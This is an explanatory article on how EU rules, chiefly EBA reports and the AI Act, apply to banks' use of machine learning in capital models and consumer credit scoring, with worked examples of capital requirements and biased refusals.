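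The EBA published a report on big data and advanced analytics in January 2020, eight months after Campa took office. It described the data, technology, governance and methods that banks need to use these tools, and listed explainability and fairness among the conditions for trusting them. In November 2021 the EBA published a discussion paper on whether banks could use machine learning in internal ratings-based (IRB) models, the supervisor-approved models that banks use to estimate credit risk and therefore how much capital they must hold. Banks were already using machine learning to decide on loans but mostly avoided it when calculating capital requirements.

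Some hoped the EBA would make supervisors more consistent. WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks’ machine learning use* mentions complaints that national regulators applied the existing rules differently, giving banks in some countries an advantage.

The formula for capital shows what is at stake. For a mortgage, the capital rules set the requirement per euro lent at

K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

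PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, LGD is the share of the loan the bank would then lose, N is the standard normal distribution function, and R is a correlation that the law fixes at 0.15 for mortgages. The first part estimates the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the defaults the bank expects in an average year, which it should cover from its provisions. The results below are for a €200,000 mortgage with an LGD of 20 percent.

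| Estimated probability of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €2,490 |
| 1.0% | €4,010 |
| 1.5% | €5,220 |

Suppose a simple model gives every borrower a 1 percent probability of default, and a machine learning model then splits them into two equal groups, at 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The average risk is the same, but the average capital requirement falls to about €3,860 because the requirement rises less steeply at higher probabilities. On €100 billion of such mortgages, the bank needs about €76 million less capital.

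If the split is real, the bank has measured its risk better, and the formula is meant to lower its requirement. But if the model has only picked up noise in old data (overfitting), the bank holds less capital against the same loans. Defaults are rare, and a bank may have only one or two recessions in its records, so a supervisor can find it hard to tell which has happened. The capital is there for recessions, and a model that predicts next year's defaults very well in good times can still be wrong about them.

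Several legal requirements add to the difficulty. Banks have to base their estimates on long-run average default rates, whereas a model that follows the latest data closely could lower capital requirements in a boom and raise them in a slump. The estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", and senior managers must understand how the rating system works. Staff have to review the model's ratings, which is difficult if they can't tell what the model has already taken into account. Supervisors must approve material changes, so a bank can't simply let the model retrain itself every month. A bank also can't easily use an advanced model for lending and a simple one for capital, because the ratings that determine capital must also play an essential role in approving loans.

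The EBA's follow-up report of August 2023 found that banks still made limited use of machine learning in IRB models. Those that used it often explained the results with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. If the average borrower has a default probability of 2 percent and an applicant gets 5 percent, the method might attribute 2 percentage points of the difference to missed payments and 1.5 to existing debt, and subtract 0.5 for a long time in the same job. This helps a loan officer see why the applicant scored badly, but it doesn't show a supervisor whether missed payments will matter as much in the next recession.

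Neither paper banned machine learning or created a separate approval process for it. The ECB, which approves the models of the largest euro-area banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain such models and to show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. This test is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of individual supervisors, which some banks had complained about. Banks also have less to gain from their own models than they used to, because since 2025 the EU has been phasing in a floor that will stop these models from reducing a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

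### How many banks use AI

Outside capital models, AI spread quickly. The EBA's figures come from surveys of banks, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Banks covered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | EU banks, in a speech by Campa | AI in at least some areas | More than 70% |
| Autumn 2023 | Banks that answered an EBA questionnaire | AI for customer support | 80% |
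| Autumn 2023 | Same questionnaire | AI for credit scoring | 74% |
| Autumn 2023 | Same questionnaire | AI for money-laundering and fraud checks | 73% |
| September 2025 | EU banks | Deploying AI | 92% |
| September 2025 | "Surveyed banks" | General-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes | 55% |

The last two figures are from the EBA's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), which does not give the number of banks or the wording of the questions. According to the factsheet, the other 8 percent of banks were all testing or discussing AI.

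In the table, the 80 percent figure covers one use of AI, while the 92 percent figure from two years later covers any use, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. The share of banks using AI for something in autumn 2023 was at least 80 percent and may have been higher. Campa's "more than 70%" is the closest match to the 92 percent, though the samples may differ. AI use almost certainly grew, but it's impossible to tell by how much from these figures. A bank with one small chatbot also counts the same in them as a bank that uses AI in every department.

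The 55 percent figure has no earlier equivalent to compare it with. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, and agentic AI means systems that carry out several steps on their own. The most common "consumer-facing" uses include detecting suspicious transactions and helping call-centre staff, so the share of banks whose customers talk directly to such a system is probably lower.

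The figures count against the view that EU rules have kept banks away from AI, though they can't show what banks would have built under lighter rules. Most of these uses face few AI-specific rules. The main exception is credit scoring, which the AI Act treats as high-risk when the applicant is a person. Almost three quarters of the responding banks already used AI for credit scoring in 2023.

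## The AI Act and credit scoring: Campa's position and its critics

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It puts extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, meaning those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They include the systems lenders use to judge whether a person is creditworthy or to produce a credit score. According to the Act's preamble, a score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or an electricity contract, and a model may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. If a bank rarely lent to immigrants, its records contain few immigrants who repaid. A model trained on those records may count an applicant's recent arrival in the country against them, although nobody at the bank chose that rule.

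### What providers and deployers must do

The provider, which develops a high-risk system, must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, document the design and make the system accurate and secure. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and trace what it did. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before the system goes into use. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. A lender must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million.

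A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, while one that buys a model is usually only a deployer. But Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* points out that a deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a system, and that financial firms often adapt bought models with their own data.

### The EBA's comparison with banking law

Campa had promised a comparison of these duties with banking law for early 2025. The EBA began the work that January, and Campa reported the results to the European Commission in a letter dated 21 November. The letter went to John Berrigan and Roberto Viola, who ran the departments for financial services and digital policy, and its annex matched the Act's requirements to banking and payments rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). The Commission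 received it about ten weeks before its guidelines on high-risk systems were due, on 2 February 2026.

In the letter and a factsheet published with it, the EBA found "no significant contradictions" between the Act and banking and payments law. It thought existing law already gave banks a comprehensive framework for managing risk, though they would need to do some work to fit it together with the Act. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* adds that the agency saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones. The EBA cautioned that the exercise was neither guidance nor a legal position, so a bank could not use it as a defence against a fine.

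The detailed ratings are less reassuring than the summary. The EBA rated only one pair of rules "fully aligned", meaning substantively identical, according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025). That pair was the consumer's right to an explanation in the AI Act and in the Consumer Credit Directive. It rated most of the others "partially aligned" or "complementary", and left about a third unrated because banking law had no comparable provision.

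Without contradictions, a bank can obey both sets of rules, but obeying one may not satisfy the other. The unrated third of the duties is consistent with the EBA's conclusion, because a duty with no counterpart in banking law cannot conflict with that law. However, banks also have the least to build on when meeting these duties.

The Act lets banks use their existing arrangements to meet some duties, though not most of them. For example, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law satisfies most of the requirement for a quality management system, and it can keep its AI systems' logs with its other regulatory records.

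Campa's position here comes from a letter he signed on behalf of the European Banking Authority. The letter is about credit scoring and gives no evidence of his views on other risks from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices or many banks relying on the same model.

### One refused loan

Suppose Marta, a self-employed cleaner, asks a bank for €15,000 to replace her heating. The bank's own machine learning model puts her chance of default at 6 percent. The bank's limit is 5 percent, and a loan officer confirms the refusal.

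Under the AI Act, the officer must have the training and authority to overrule the model, and must know that people tend to trust a computer's answer too readily. The capital rules also require human review of ratings from a bank's internal models. But that review is meant to find wrongly rated borrowers, because they distort the bank's capital, and Marta never became a borrower. The EBA's 2020 guidelines on lending come closer, since lenders are expected to prevent bias in automated credit decisions under them. But they are written for the bank's policies and procedures, while the AI Act also requires the provider to build oversight into the system.

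The EBA rated the AI Act and the new Consumer Credit Directive fully aligned on Marta's right to an explanation. The directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, lets her ask how the automated assessment worked, give her own view and request a review of the decision. The AI Act would entitle her to know what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. But the directive does not cover mortgages. If Marta had applied for one, the older Mortgage Credit Directive would require the bank to tell her promptly that it had refused and, where relevant, that the decision was based on automated processing. It would not give her the same right to an explanation, so the AI Act would add more for mortgages than for consumer credit.

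The AI Act overlaps less with existing financial rules on incident reporting. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA considered the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complementary to rules in the capital directive, the capital regulation, payments law and DORA. If the scoring system crashed for a day, DORA could require the bank to report the failure. If it ran without interruption but unlawfully turned down immigrants for two years, there might be no technology failure to report. The AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. Where a bank already has equivalent reporting duties, the Act requires additional reports only for these breaches. The legislators had already removed much of the duplication while keeping a reporting duty that DORA lacks.

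Before using the model, the bank has to describe who the model will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. Nothing in the capital rules requires this. The closest existing duty is the data protection assessment under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and the bank can use that assessment for part of the work. A method that the Commission issued for AI researchers with EU funding gives some idea of what a rights assessment involves. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. They may not average across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. In a bank's accounts, by contrast, profits on some loans can offset losses on others.

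### Does overlap amount to equal protection?

For a single decision on Marta's loan, the bank may need a data protection assessment, a fundamental-rights assessment, a technology risk assessment under DORA and a validation report on the model. Each must describe much of the same data and safeguards. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, wants a single assessment made up of modules that firms can reuse under different laws. This would save work without reducing Marta's protection, as long as it kept a module for each duty that only one law imposes.

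Banks can also argue for removing some duties altogether. Hogan Lovells notes that the Act makes no special provision for banks on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, although financial law already covers all three at length. The argument is convincing for cybersecurity, because DORA already requires banks to protect and test their systems, and a second set of general security requirements would probably do little for credit applicants.

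The case is much weaker for data governance. In 2025, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks on their use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. About half had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, Linklaters reports, but the ECB found only a few examples of banks effectively adapting their data standards to AI models. The sample is small, but it suggests that years of general rules on data had not led many of these banks to deal with problems specific to AI.

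Consumer advocates look at credit scoring from the applicant's side. In their seminar presentation *Credit scoring and AI*, Martin and Müller ask whether creditworthiness assessments are relevant for the consumer or for the creditor, and question what data lenders use and how good it is. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for financial rules in the public interest, warned that a biased model could deny someone credit, according to BB.lv's *Expert* (2025).

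A safe bank can still treat applicants badly. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 3 percent of them would default. The bank's model correctly predicts a 3 percent default rate for 9,000 of them but wrongly predicts 6 percent for the other 1,000, who have recently moved to the country. If the bank rejects applicants with a predicted rate above 5 percent, it lends to the first group and refuses the second.

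| | Applicants | Predicted defaults | True defaults if given a loan | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 9,000 | 270 | 270 | Lends |
| Recent arrivals | 1,000 | 60 | 30 | Refuses |

The bank expects 270 defaults on its loans and gets 270, so its predictions look perfect, and its capital is adequate. But it has turned away 970 people who would have repaid, and it cannot learn this from its loan records because it did not lend to them. A supervisor interested only in the bank's safety would have little reason to object.

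Banking law also protects borrowers. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, and it forbids discrimination. But the assessment is mainly meant to stop people from taking on debts they can't repay. It does much less for someone who could repay and is refused. Marta might learn from her explanation that her short credit history counted against her, but not whether other people with short histories repay as reliably as everyone else.

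On this point the consumer groups have the better argument, and the EBA's ratings support them. Campa's letter is a sound response to banks' fears of conflicting rules, but it is poor evidence that existing law would protect applicants equally well without the AI Act, and the EBA did not claim that it would.

The European Parliament took a position close to the EBA's. Four days after Campa's letter, it adopted a resolution that called existing financial law "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms then used it. The resolution asked for clearer guidance rather than new legislation, but recognized that the use of AI to assess creditworthiness was becoming more common.

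### Which models count as AI

The Act's definition of AI covers systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Banks' traditional scorecards often use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. Commission guidance from 2025 indicates that the definition is not meant to cover simple traditional statistics, according to Hogan Lovells, but borderline cases still depend on the facts.

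ABBL wants the law itself to exclude linear and logistic regression. Banks know these methods well and can check them more easily than newer ones. An exclusion would give lenders certainty and might encourage them to choose models they can explain. But a readable model can still discriminate. A scorecard that takes 30 points off for living in a poor district puts applicants from that district at a disadvantage, even if everyone in the bank can see the rule. The simplicity of the method is a good reason to require less documentation, but not to drop the bias checks.

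The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, more than three months late. Under the draft, a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. Having a human sign off on each decision does not change that classification.

| What the AI system is for | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
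| Scores that a credit agency shares with landlords or phone companies | Yes |
| Assessing people and setting their interest rate in one process | Yes |
| Setting the rate separately, from an existing score | No |
| Assessing companies only | No |
| Scoring people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No |
| Detecting forged documents in applications | No |
| Valuing a home offered as security | No |
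| Watching existing borrowers for signs of default | No |
| Calculating the bank's capital only | No |

The exclusion of separate pricing is the most questionable part of the draft. At an interest rate of 7 percent, Marta's loan would cost about €297 a month over five years. At 15 percent it would cost about €357 a month, or roughly €3,600 more in total. A high enough price has the same effect as a refusal. The draft bars splitting one high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, but that rule would not cover a genuinely separate pricing model.

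Banks also worried that the AI Act would cover their capital models, because they have to use the same IRB ratings in lending. Under the draft, a system that both calculates capital and scores applicants is high-risk. If the bank has separate systems, only the one that scores applicants is high-risk, even if it uses the capital model's output. DLA Piper (2026) welcomed the financial clarifications but doubted that they would solve many of the sector's difficulties. Authorities will still have to decide case by case whether a bank has one system or two.

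### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. For banks' credit scoring, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor, but a country may choose another body. A large euro-area bank could therefore answer to the ECB for its capital, to one national authority for its scoring system and to another for data protection.

In February 2024, the Risk.net article *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* (Clancy, 2024) cited a policy-maker who feared that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's supervision of models. For example, the authority enforcing the AI Act might order a bank to remove a variable that disadvantages recent arrivals. If the bank uses the same model to calculate its capital requirements, it may need the ECB's approval for the change, and the ECB may find that the new version predicts defaults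 less well. The Commission's draft helps a little, since a bank can set up the revised model in a test environment without triggering the Act's duties until the supervisor approves it, but it does not settle what happens if the two authorities disagree.

In an opinion on the law to amend the AI Act, the European Central Bank (2026) distinguished its own work from that of the market surveillance authorities. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it left them to find and punish breaches but wanted a clear legal basis for exchanging information. The EBA also relied mainly on cooperation. Giving financial supervisors the job of market surveillance makes sense, because they already employ people who understand credit models. But they're used to checking whether a bank will get its money back, and they would have to learn to look for the 970 good borrowers it turned away.

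### The delay to December 2027

The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, two days before the date on Campa's letter, the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators instead made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026.

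Banks had pressed for the delay. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper from AFME, the lobby group that Adam Farkas left the EBA to run, made postponement the highest priority. ABBL had asked for a delay until August 2028. The banks' complaint was reasonable, since the Commission had missed its own deadline for explaining which systems were high-risk. However, the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026, as Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

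BEUC opposed the delay. When the Council adopted the law in June, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the fact that the stricter rules for credit scoring had survived but called the delay a setback for consumers. Applicants must wait 16 months longer for those protections, although the older laws on credit, privacy and discrimination still apply.

Some may wait much longer, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) objected to extending this grace period. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could avoid duties that apply to an identical model launched by a competitor a month later. The exemption also gives the first bank a reason to delay major improvements, including ones that would make the model fairer. Banks eventually have to rebuild their models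 as customers and the economy change, so the exemption should end at some point, but the law sets no deadline for private lenders to replace old models.

*Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, November 2026) reported that Isaca, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, was urging lenders to test their scoring for bias because retraining a model takes months. A bank that finds a problem with a new model in autumn 2027 may not have time to fix it.

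François-Louis Michaud succeeded Campa in April 2026 and inherited the EBA's plans for 2026 and 2027. The agency had promised to encourage a common approach among financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities, advise the Commission's AI Office and join a group on financial services under the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. It had not planned new guidelines. Michaud may have to reconsider that choice if national authorities reach different conclusions about the same kind of scoring model after December 2027.
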